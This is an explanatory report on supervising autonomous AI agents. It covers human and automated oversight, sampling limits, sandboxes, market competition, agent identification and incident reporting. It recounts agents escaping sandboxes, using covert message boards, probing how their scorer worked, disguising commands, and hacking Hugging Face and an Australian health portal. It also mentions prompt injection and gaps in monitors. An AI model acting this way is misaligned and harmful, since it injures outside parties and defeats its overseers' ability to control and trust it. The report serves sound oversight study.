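# Overseeing autonomous AI agents, and whether safety rules protect large AI firms from competition

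## AI agents, human oversight and the firms in the market

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser, a code editor, an email account or a payment card, with little or no human approval of each step. A chatbot might recommend a kettle, but an agent can also order it with someone's money. Colville (2026) recounts in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that since mid-2026 all the major AI companies have released agents for the general public, and that governments, websites and the companies themselves have begun to limit what agents may do. People do struggle to watch software that works alone, to stop it in time, and to say afterwards who is responsible for what it did, and the limits address these problems. But the limits also affect which firms can build agents and where those agents can work,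 and critics accuse the largest firms of using safety to shut out smaller and open-source rivals.

Official definitions emphasise independence. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, in *AI agents* (2026), quotes the European Commission's wording, under which agents "operate autonomously, meaning they are not directly controlled by a human". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, offers a more usable test. An agent must do most of a task without continuous input, work towards a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, have write access to a computer so that it can change things, and cope with loosely worded instructions. The survey also grades autonomy on a five-level scale by the user's remaining role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at the most autonomous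 level.

### One purchase, from instruction to payment

On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents, called dots, buy things for a limited group of paying subscribers in the United States. Suppose a subscriber with a card saved in the wallet asks her agent for a kettle under $60. The agent picks one and prepares the merchant's checkout page. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026), she sees the merchant, item, total and card, and the purchase cannot proceed until she approves it with her face, fingerprint or another supported check. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own expiry date and security code. The merchant charges the token, so neither the agent nor the merchant handles the real card number. The merchant still has to confirm the order.

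She is the user. The developer is the firm that builds the model, here OpenAI. The deployer is the firm or person that puts an agent to work, which is also OpenAI here because it runs dots as a service. The platform is the site or operating system on which the agent acts. In this case it is the merchant's shop, or her phone's operating system if the agent works through her apps. Her bank and the card network assess the transaction as they would any other.

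Different firms often fill these roles. HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, offers an agent called Breeze that runs only on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's business customers configure it for their own purposes. Staufer and colleagues point out that in such products the platform cannot foresee every use and the business customer cannot inspect the underlying model.

### Four abilities that make up oversight

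Human oversight of an agent means that people can see what it does, approve or refuse its steps, stop it, and establish afterwards who is responsible. The wallet offers a fair amount of each, largely because a purchase, unlike a long coding or research job, is a short task with one obvious moment of decision.

Seeing requires some record of the agent's actions. Of the 30 products in the 2025 index, ten gave users a detailed trace of actions and reasoning, and six gave a summary of the reasoning without a detailed record of the tools. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or a notice only when the user hit a limit. (These numbers date from the end of 2025, and the researchers read public documentation without testing the products, so a gap may sometimes be a gap in the paperwork.)

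Coding agents tended to ask for approval before they edited a file or ran a command, while several browser agents asked only at risky steps such as logging in or paying. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave the user no way to step in once the task had started. Firms expect people to want fewer prompts over time. OpenAI plans to let wallet users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* (2026). Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* (2026) reports that such limits already exist. Both articles say users must approve each purchase at launch. A Visa executive told The Next Web, in *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* (2026), that the agent will offer to stop checking after a thousand approvals. However, the Polish news report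 *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) cites an Okta survey in which only 31% of respondents would let an agent complete a purchase unchecked.

Twenty of the 30 products documented a way to pause or stop the agent, but four that ran autonomously documented none, and some business platforms offered only a switch that halted every agent at once. Timing also matters, because the kettle buyer can refuse the purchase for free when the agent prompts her but needs a refund if she changes her mind a minute later.

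Responsibility is clearest when a business uses an agent with its own customers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that firms are responsible for an agent's actions as they would be for an employee's, even if another company built the agent, and that a breach of consumer law can cost them up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Responsibility is less clear when consumers use their own agents. When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June 2026, The Next Web noted that nobody had settled who takes the loss if an agent buys the wrong thing.

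### Who sells agents in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the market, with a combined share of over 84% according to the Autorité. Other firms also build on their models, and almost all the agents in the 2025 index ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A firm that builds an agent on one of these models therefore often buys from a competitor.

The large platforms form a second group, and Google belongs to both. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple own products and services people already use, such as phones, email, office software, messaging apps and shops. Colville lists 29 Google products around its Gemini assistant and 18 Microsoft products around Copilot. The National Law Review's *Critical AI Competition Question* (2026) argues that this kind of integration can give a firm a real advantage even if the firm does nothing improper, because a rival has to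 persuade office workers to leave a program they already have open. Agents may also be harder to leave than chatbots. Von Thun's *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (2026) argues that it is hard to leave an agent that knows its owner's habits and has access to her bank, calendar and email. Von Thun directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power.

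The Autorité found that smaller developers, among them Perplexity and France's Mistral, face higher barriers to growing than to starting. They can avoid the enormous cost of training a model by renting one or using one that a cloud provider offers openly. But to grow, a small firm must pay to reach users whom Google reaches by default, and it lacks the usage data that large firms collect. It also pays for computing every time someone uses its agent, and that cost rises steeply when the agent works through many steps.

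The remaining group publishes open-weight models. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Strictly, an open-source model also needs an open licence, the code, and information about the training data. People use the two terms loosely, and agents add to the confusion because the software that steers an agent can be open while the model it calls is closed, as with OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI in the 2025 index. The best-known open-weight families, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, come from China. By one estimate, they and their peers trail the leading American models by only a few months. Customers can run open-weight models on their own machines, adapt them and pay less. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) explains that other people can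 also remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests and share the altered copy.

Developers of language models appear to face real competition, but the supply of what their models depend on is heavily concentrated. According to a 2026 OECD policy brief, the number of developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. Firms that offer the best performance for a given price tend to hold that position for only a few months. The price index counts tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and agents use far more of them per task, so an agent's work may not have become cheaper. The brief also reports that Nvidia had 90% of the market for AI chips in 2023, and it warns that large integrated firms could use lobbying to shape regulation.

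*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) identifies four areas where large firms can put pressure on small ones: computing power, data, access to models, and distribution. As an example of a monopoly holding back innovation, it cites AT&T, which invented the answering machine while it controlled the telephone market but kept it from being sold for fear of harming its own business.

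### The dispute over binding rules

Many researchers, and some of the firms, want binding rules because they doubt that voluntary care will last. A company that spends months on testing can lose customers to one that skips it, and a legal minimum would hold both to the same standard. They can point to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got around the restrictions on an internal test and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The developers of 25 of the 30 products in the 2025 index disclosed no internal safety results, and Staufer and colleagues took this as a sign that voluntary reporting is not enough. Leading executives went further in September 2026 and called for a slower pace of development.

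Critics answer that such rules can become a barrier to entry, meaning a cost or condition that newcomers must meet and established firms can easily absorb. A ten-person company may not be able to hire a compliance department, as a large laboratory can. Some duties also assume that developers control their models, but they lose that control once they publish the weights. The firms that warn most loudly about safety sell closed models, which cheaper open models undercut. Von Thun accepts that many of the safety concerns are sincere, but he told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let the companies "form a safety cartel".

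### Four questions for any restriction

European law already contains a test for disputes like this. Under the Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest online platforms, a platform may act to protect the integrity of its system if the measure is justified, strictly necessary and proportionate, as Bologa (2026) sets out in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*. Four plainer questions cover similar ground, and they work for a law or a laboratory's decision as well as for a platform's ban:

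1. Is the risk documented?
2. Does the restriction reduce it?
3. Does the firm apply it to itself?
4. Would a measure less harmful to rivals do as well?

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent soon after its release, citing privacy and security. Amazon also has its own agent, Alexa, towards which it steers its customers. The security concern has some support. Security researchers found in 2025 that text planted on a web page could make Perplexity's Comet carry out an attacker's commands, a weakness known as prompt injection. That is evidence about browser agents in general, and Amazon would still need to show that it applies to Muse.

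A block keeps out agents that identify themselves, but six of the 30 products in the 2025 index made their traffic look like an ordinary person's browsing, and a ban could push users towards such tools. It also matters whether Alexa has to pass the same security checks as outside agents before it can access a customer's account. Regulators can require such equal treatment. The European Commission's July 2026 decision on Android lets Google set eligibility conditions for some of the features that rival assistants want, but Google's own services must meet them too.

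In October, Walmart announced that it would admit outside AI agents under certain conditions. Each agent gets a separate profile on the customer's account and never receives her card details. The customer approves every purchase unless she sets a spending limit, and agents that break the rules lose access. If those terms work in practice, a complete ban becomes harder to justify, though Amazon might argue that its risks are different.

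The four questions leave out the firm's motive because a restriction's motive and its effect need different evidence. Internal documents, lobbying records and a firm's willingness to accept a rule that hurts its own sales are evidence of motive. The evidence of effect is how many rivals entered or gave up, what happened to prices, and whether incidents became rarer. A rule can ruin a firm's competitors even if the firm proposed it sincerely, or prevent a disaster even if the firm's motives were cynical. In practice, as Bologa argues, scrutiny of an incumbent's security claim must be able to confirm the claim as well as reject it.

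Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the calls to slow down came at a "very suspicious" moment, just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American firms on price. She also believes that the companies are worried about the risks. The calls came within months of the Hugging Face break-in as well, so their timing alone does not show whether the firms were motivated by concern about the risks or by commercial interest.

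## Why agents that act alone are hard to supervise

Unlike the agent that bought the kettle, one that rewrites a program or works on a research problem may take thousands of actions, any of which could delete something important. Its supervisor can approve every action or only the risky ones, have a second AI model approve them, read a sample of the records afterwards, limit what the agent can access, or rely on being able to stop it. A careful team will combine several of these methods. The methods fail in different ways, and in the summer of 2026 several of them failed at once at OpenAI.

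### Approving every step

Step-by-step approval gives a person the chance to refuse anything harmful before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026, with a prompt that the user clicked to allow or refuse each action. Much of the best evidence on how people supervise agents concerns this one product, because Anthropic has published detailed figures about it. (Anthropic also makes the automatic reviewer that replaced the prompts, so its comparisons of the two deserve some caution.)

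Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work, so they do object when asked about the whole job. But a developer might reject a plan because she dislikes the design, so these rejections are weak evidence that users would spot a dangerous command.

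Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a clearly dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with the dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline that researchers call approval fatigue. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and an engineer with a live customer database might check more carefully. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline, because they were equally low at the start of the session.

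Permission prompts constantly interrupt users, and many turn them off to avoid this. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

### What experienced users do instead

People who use agents a lot tend to stop approving and start watching. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's February 2026 study of millions of interactions, found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. They broke into about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch between the moment the agent starts working and the moment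 it stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but users mostly interrupted for mundane reasons. The most common reason was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and the second was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to prevent harm. Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories, so the percentages are rough.

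Most unattended runs were short at that time, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. By August, Anthropic was recommending its newer models for work that runs for hours.

People were also less involved in harder tasks. In the study's sample of nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's API, the interface that other firms use to build on its models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude Code partly made up for this in its own sessions by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but that helps only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

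### Twelve hundred agents at once

Everything so far assumes one person supervising one agent. Suppose instead that a firm runs 1,200 agents, each taking 60 actions an hour, and that a reviewer needs 20 seconds to judge an action. The agents would take 72,000 actions an hour, which would take 400 hours to review. To keep up, the firm would need 400 people reviewing at all times, or 1,200 people working eight-hour shifts around the clock, which is one person for each agent.

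| What people review | Actions per hour | Reviewers at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 72,000 | 400 |
| Irreversible actions only (0.8%) | 576 | about 3 |
| A random 1% | 720 | 4 |

In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Because such steps are rare, firms like to ask for approval only at risky steps. This catches dangers that somebody foresaw, with less than a hundredth of the work of reviewing everything, but it fails when harm comes from a step that nobody thought to list. In the July 2026 incident, agents passed messages to one another by creating folders in a shared store of software, and no sensible list of risky actions would include making a folder.

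Reading a random sample costs about the same and works badly for rare events. With a 1% sample, there is a 99% chance that nobody reads a single disastrous action. If an agent takes ten bad actions, there is still about a 90% chance that nobody reads any of them, and it would have to take 69 before the reviewer was more likely than not to read at least one. The reviewer must also recognise the bad action. If she did no better than Anthropic's testers, she would read and recognise a single bad action about once in 735 attempts, although a specialist with nothing else to do would presumably do better. She also reads the log after the event, too late to stop the agent from deleting a database.

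The firm could instead pick 12 of the 1,200 agents and read everything they did. If 700 agents were misbehaving, the sample would almost certainly include some of them. If only ten were, it would miss them all about nine times in ten. Sampling can therefore show that a problem is widespread, but is a poor way to find an isolated one. It is also slow, because a log of two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person about 100 hours to read.

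### Letting another model do the reviewing

A firm that cannot hire 400 reviewers can use software to review every action. Claude Code's automatic reviewer, called auto mode, became the default for new sessions on most subscription plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it reads the user's messages and the command the agent is about to run. It never sees the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower pass then reasons about it. When the reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to a person.

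An early version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. In the 1,200-agent example, that rate would block 288 harmless actions an hour, though the agents could work around most of these blocks by themselves. The same version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

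By August the automatic reviewer was blocking 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. It blocked 800 that the testers approved. It allowed 116, and the testers stopped six of those, or 5%. A tired person checking commands after the automatic reviewer would add very little, at least if she reviewed them the way these testers did.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model did the grading.

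The results depend heavily on the test. Apollo Research, a safety firm working with Anthropic, designed attacks to find the reviewer's weak points. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an earlier version missed 81% of the risky actions in a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous cases. That account is second-hand and the version is outdated, but it suggests that the 89% figure holds for obviously dangerous commands.

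The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic review is better than asking people to click OK all day. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions. He describes a malicious software package that he doubts any version of auto mode could catch, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do damage. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

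### Limiting what an agent can reach, and stopping it

Willison's preference has a clear advantage because limits on permissions work even if nobody is watching. An agent with no network connection cannot send out a company's files, even if it badly misunderstands its instructions. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a virtual computer with restricted access to everything outside it.

Someone has to configure a sandbox for each new tool, and many jobs are impossible without network access. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article for customers, writes that human review of every command becomes "the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. People under that pressure loosen the limits. Many of the standing rules that Claude Code users write allow any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which permits almost anything.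 Even a strict sandbox usually needs some outside connection, for example to install software, and the agent can probe that connection for weaknesses.

A stop control is the last resort, and it depends on the other methods. Somebody has to notice the problem, have the authority to act, and know which agents to stop. Stopping agents over a false alarm can waste days of expensive computing. A stopped agent may also leave behind stolen passwords or altered files that another agent can use.

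### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, to measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, although they could fetch software from an internal package store. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, with reduced safeguards.

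Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. They left messages for one another in the package store and used flaws in it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, using flaws in its systems and login details that people had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

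Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments. The attack on Hugging Face involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

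The agents had no evident wish to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI reported that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, and METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already obtained the flags illegitimately and expected the scorer to check how they had got them, though OpenAI's version made no such check. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, and carried on, which a monitor reading that reasoning could have caught.

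OpenAI's staff saw parts of this weeks earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the volume of agent activity crashed the store. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the route they knew about.

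Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had used a different flaw to get back online and had set up a new message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or what it implied. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

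Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity, and on 20 July they linked it to the attack on Hugging Face and began shutting things down. By then a different internal model had found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access.

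Stopping the agents also took more than one attempt. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

Investigating the incident afterwards was almost as hard. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. These AI analysts produced more than a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One summary did not make clear that an agent's plainly deceptive act was malicious. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, and METR could not rule out that they had misled its investigators.

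The records were imperfect. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agent had disguised at least one command as another, always as a small test. METR found no larger tampering but could not rule it out. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its own monitors read, so METR and OpenAI may be describing different records.

### A warning, or a failure of containment

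OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. On this reading, capable agents can now get around technical controls, cooperate through channels nobody gave them, and attack outsiders without being told to. OpenAI's study of its training runs supports this. The prototype's attempts to probe its surroundings became more common during one of the runs that produced it, in part because successful cheating earned it rewards.

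The other reading is that OpenAI ran agents that were unusually good at hacking, with their safeguards off, in a poorly secured environment. Many of the agents shared one set of login details for the package store. Outsiders had also left security gaps. The agents used the cloud computing company Modal as a staging post, and Willison quotes its chief technology officer as saying that a customer had published an access point anyone on the internet could use. Ordinary security practice would have closed several of these gaps.

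OpenAI's follow-up tests support the containment reading. When it ran the model with the instructions and surrounding software used in its products, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and a monitor built after an incident can be expected to catch that incident. METR's investigation did not cover the safeguards or OpenAI's response.

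Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. On 8 May, two months before the attack, an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to break through the package store to reach the internet, but failed. Nobody had asked that agent to hack anything, so the cyber test cannot be the whole cause. The two readings are therefore compatible. Training encouraged the behaviour, and weak containment allowed it to become an attack on another company.

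It is still unclear how often agents would behave this way with all the usual safeguards on. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to specific training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause, work that could take weeks or months.

In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw the alert and let the run continue. One of the company's remedies is a new procedure under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests by type of agent or task, and to end them automatically if nobody responds.

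### Which firms need oversight first

Agents have overstepped at other companies too. Anthropic's internal log records that one agent deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter a live database. Anthropic's automatic reviewer later stopped an agent that was about to destroy training jobs running on hundreds of chips. METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

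Published incident counts are a poor way to rank OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, because they depend on how many agents a firm runs, how often they misbehave, whether the firm notices and whether it tells anyone. If Google or Meta has published fewer cases than OpenAI, its agents may be safer, or it may test them less aggressively or disclose less. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym with safeguards off and then let outsiders read the transcripts, so a long public record was almost inevitable. A regulator that relied on these counts would reward firms for disclosing less. METR had a related worry, that its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in.

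The conditions behind the incident are a better guide to where supervision should start. The incident took a highly capable model, a very large computing budget for each task, many agents running in parallel, reduced safeguards and an indirect route to the internet. Few firms other than the leading developers can combine all of these, which is a reason to start with them. The incident is also a reason to look at their internal tests as well as their products, since OpenAI never intended to sell the prototype and a rule that applied only when a company releases a model would have missed it. A small firm that runs a booking agent on a rented model meets few of these conditions, though it still has to supervise what the agent does to its customers. The group of firms that can meet them all could grow quickly, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable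 abilities soon.

Any such assessment also depends on knowing whose agents did what. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and OpenAI came forward five days after the public disclosure. The two companies made the connection by comparing stolen login details, which matched. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records, so it might have identified OpenAI without help. If the agents had belonged to a firm with poorer logs or less willingness to come forward, the attack might never have been attributed to any company.

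## Identifying agents and tracing responsibility for what they do

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, and nobody at the agency noticed. OpenAI had asked the agent, in an internal test, to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to make the Medicare site's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

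Services Australia learned of the break-in when OpenAI emailed the agency in September. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" otherwise, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

A website that notices something odd often cannot tell whether the visitor is an agent, or whose agent it is. Its server receives the internet address a request came from and a line of text in which the visitor's software gives its name. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain why neither is reliable. Any program can give any name, and an agent that drives an ordinary browser has an innocent reason to give the browser's name, since pages may otherwise display badly. The address often belongs to a cloud company that rents machines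 to many customers. Amazon has complained that Perplexity's shopping agent did not identify itself.

The instructions an agent received are even harder to establish. In the Medicare case, the instruction was harmless, so reading it would not have warned anyone. The useful evidence was the record of what the agent did next, which OpenAI held.

### Labels for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) describes an agent identifier, a marker on some of an agent's outputs that shows certain parties whether an AI agent is involved and which one. An "agent card" could carry more information about the agent. If each agent had a unique identifier, an investigator could trace an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer.

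*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes a separate ID for each running copy of a system, which would help people stop agents as well as assign blame. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident shared one set of login details, which identified the group but not the individual agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs to the process numbers that an operating system gives to running programs, which let an administrator halt one program without stopping the rest.

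An attacker could use an agent's ID to single out that agent and the person behind it. Adoption is also uneven, because a service that deals only with agents can refuse any without an ID, but a public website also serves people and ordinary software, which have none. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that it was too early to tell whether ID schemes would work at scale.

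### Signed requests

One scheme, Web Bot Auth, is already in use. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. Their September 2026 text is a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

An agent's operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address. When the agent requests a page from a site, its software signs parts of the request with the private key and sends the signature with the address of the public key. The site fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature against it. If they match, the request came from someone who holds a private key belonging to that address. If the public key is in a reserved place on a company's own domain, the site can attribute the request to that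 company.

The signature doesn't prove that the agent is harmless or that anyone has authorised what it is doing. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again at another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the method for honest operators that want sites to recognise them. Unless the operator signs the details of each request, someone who copies a signature can reuse it on the same site until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. An operator whose private key is stolen can only take down the public key and wait for sites to refresh their saved copies.

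If OpenAI had signed everything that left its test machines, Services Australia could have found OpenAI's address in its own records, once it had a reason to look. But an agent that gets out by a route its operator never intended, as the Hugging Face agents did, would probably leave no signature.

The method also identifies only the operator. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* distinguishes bots that one company runs for itself from services that many customers direct, and warns that a site may trust such a service without trusting every customer. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the customer. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individuals, because sites could use them to track people. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* reports Cloudflare's argument that someone whose assistant books concert tickets needs the same anonymity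 as someone who books them by hand. Privacy is a good reason for this limit, but the limit means a site needs the operator's help to find the user.

### Activity logs

That help depends on logs. The legal scholar Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that agents have an advantage over human workers here, because developers can build them to record everything they do.

Searching those records can be very expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to look for other incidents, with AI models on some 7,000 dedicated processors helping to review about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. Few companies could afford such a search, although few would have as much data to search. The company whose agents misbehaved also holds the records, so outsiders depend on it to look and to report honestly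 what it finds.

### Payment credentials

Shops have a commercial reason to recognise agents, because software that blocks bots can also turn away customers. Visa says its Trusted Agent Protocol is meant to solve this problem, among others. The protocol uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth, and Visa keeps a registry of the agents it has approved.

According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, an approved agent signs its request to a shop. It declares that it has come to look at products or to buy, sends data showing whether its owner already has an account there, and may add payment details. The shop, or the network company that handles its traffic, checks the signature against Visa's registry.

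This tells the shop more than a signature alone would, since it connects the agent to a customer and a purpose. But the purpose is only a category. If a subscriber asks for a kettle under $60 and the agent orders one for $90, its declaration that it came to buy is still true. Settling that dispute would require a record of what the subscriber asked for and approved. ChatGPT Wallet's approval screen could supply part of that record, at least while people still approve each purchase.

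### Incident reports

Labels and signatures help a victim that is already looking, but one that has noticed nothing depends on the developer to report the incident, which can be slow, as the Medicare case shows.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
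| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI found the break-in during a review of old test and training runs that it began after the Hugging Face incident. It told no one in Australia for about four weeks after that. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as deeply disappointed by the delay. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. OpenAI then sent its message to a public address for security tips, where it sat for almost 36 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*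 reports Kwon's explanation that staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical contacts.

The government was also slow, and its AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email. The agency's security chief wrote that he would seek an agreement barring OpenAI from publishing anything about the breach without mutual consent. A rule that requires developers to tell only the victim could therefore leave the public and other possible victims uninformed.

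OpenAI says it now notifies affected parties before it fully understands an incident, and that real-time monitoring let it alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. It told the inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering. A reporting deadline that started when a developer learned of a breach could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that unless the law also required developers to monitor their agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now checking tests back to November 2025.

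### Who answers for the harm

The government is still considering whether the hack broke Australian law. Responsibility was fairly simple to trace once Services Australia knew whose agent it was, because OpenAI had built the model, run the agent and set the task. In most commercial uses, several firms share those roles.

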